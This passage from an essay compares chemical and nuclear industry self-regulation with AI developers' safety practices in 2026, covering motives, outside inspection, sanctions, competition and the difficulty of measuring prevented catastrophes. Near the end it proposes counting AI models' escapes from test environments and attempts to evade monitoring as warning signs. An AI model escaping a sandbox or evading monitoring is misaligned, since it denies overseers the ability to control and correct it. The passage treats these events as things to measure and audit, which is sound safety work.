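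A promise made freely should be worth more than one made under threat, which suggests that motives matter. *Why Companies Go Green* (Bansal and Roth, 2000) examined 53 companies in Britain and Japan and found three motives for responding to environmental problems. The first was competitiveness, since polluting less may cut a company's costs or win it customers. The second was legitimacy, the wish to meet the expectations of regulators, neighbours and the public. The third was ecological responsibility, a sense that the company ought to protect the environment.

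Legitimacy resembles the reputation motive in AI, and ecological responsibility resembles the safety motive. Competitiveness doesn't fit either very well. An AI developer that tests its agents because customers won't buy unreliable ones may care little about its image or strangers' safety, and may still prevent some harm. But Bansal and Roth studied why companies act, not how much pollution each motive prevented. The studies of Responsible Care and the Clean Air Act measure outcomes but can only infer motives, and no study here follows the same companies from motive to result.

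### Which of these conditions AI research meets

King says the factors that make self-regulation effective include pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, clear and impartial evaluation, and third-party checks. He and Lenox had earlier proposed that a scheme may need sanctions from "informed outsiders", who are independent enough to be fair and know enough to tell a good company from a bad one. The table compares the two industries with AI.

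| Condition | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO | AI research in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection by others | Companies assessed themselves | INPO staff and people from other companies inspected every plant | Some outside testing, mostly at a company's invitation |
| Sanctions | Expulsion, which the association never used | Peer pressure, insurance costs, appeals to a company's board and referral to the regulator | Mostly bad publicity; fines for breaking some legal duties |
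| Law behind the scheme | Pollution law, but no regulator enforced the codes | A regulator that could close a plant | New laws in California and the European Union, though companies still write many of their own rules |
| Measurable outcomes | Toxic emissions from every large plant | Performance ratings for every plant | No agreed measure of harm prevented |

The AI industry now meets the first condition better than Responsible Care did in its first decade. The four organisations that OpenAI let onto its premises in November 2026 are the closest it has to informed outsiders, and the companies in that year's White House accord have promised to hire auditors. But INPO did not need a plant's invitation to inspect it, and its inspectors did not risk losing their next contract by reporting honestly. Assessors who work only for companies that agree to be assessed will also tend to see the more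 careful ones.

AI developers can be sanctioned, but the sanctions have little track record. INPO's members, by contrast, had seen a plant close because INPO brought in the regulator. California's fines for breaking a safety framework are new, and developers still write the frameworks themselves. Short and Toffel's findings suggest that regular inspection may matter as much as the size of the penalty, but inspectors have little to check if a framework is vague.

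Like nuclear power, frontier AI has few companies, so they can watch one another more easily than 1,500 chemical companies could. They may also share a reputation. The hacking incidents of 2026 involved several developers, and the government responded by calling in the whole industry. Chemical companies also shared a reputation after Bhopal, but their programme didn't make its members cleaner. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, explains that when one company's failure hurts the whole industry, each company is tempted to leave the effort to the others. INPO could counter that temptation because it inspected every plant and put pressure on the worst.

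Competition is a larger difference. Government regulation limited competition between nuclear companies, so a company was unlikely to lose customers by telling another how it had avoided an accident. An AI developer that did the same might give away a commercial advantage. It may even gain from a rival's accident, as Anthropic stood to when OpenAI slowed its research after the Hugging Face break-in. Antitrust rules also limit what the industry can do about this, because they often restrict how far companies may punish a competitor for breaking a collective agreement.

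### The problem of measuring what didn't happen

The comparison fails most seriously on measurement. A chemical plant releases pollution every year, at a known address, in amounts its owner must report. Even with 22,476 yearly observations of plants, King and Lenox found the effect of membership hard to determine. They worked in a country with detailed reporting rules, on one of its most closely measured industries, and warned that in many others a study like theirs "would be almost impossible".

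Researchers can't observe the catastrophes that AI review prevents. Suppose a developer without review has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, and review halves that chance. Researchers who followed ten developers with review and ten without it for ten years would expect, on average, 0.5 catastrophes in the first group and one in the second. Quite possibly neither group would have any, and the researchers would learn almost nothing about the effect of review, even though it had halved the risk.

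Severe nuclear accidents are also too rare to count in this way. Operators can instead monitor events that might lead to one, such as unplanned shutdowns and safety equipment failures. AI developers could do the same with escapes from test environments, attempts to evade monitoring, and the time staff take to notice them. If every developer reported these figures using the same definitions, outsiders could see whether a company's figures improved after it strengthened its reviews.

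Such counts could mislead, because a company that tests its models more aggressively or monitors them more closely will record more escapes and could look worse than a careless one, just as the more scrupulous chemical companies may have looked dirtier. An auditor could partly correct for this by running the same tests at each company and checking how many incidents that company's monitoring caught.

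The measures would also miss harm from publishing research, because it happens far from the company. A reviewer who prevented a fraud by keeping the most persuasive arguments out of the savings coach paper would have no record of having done so.
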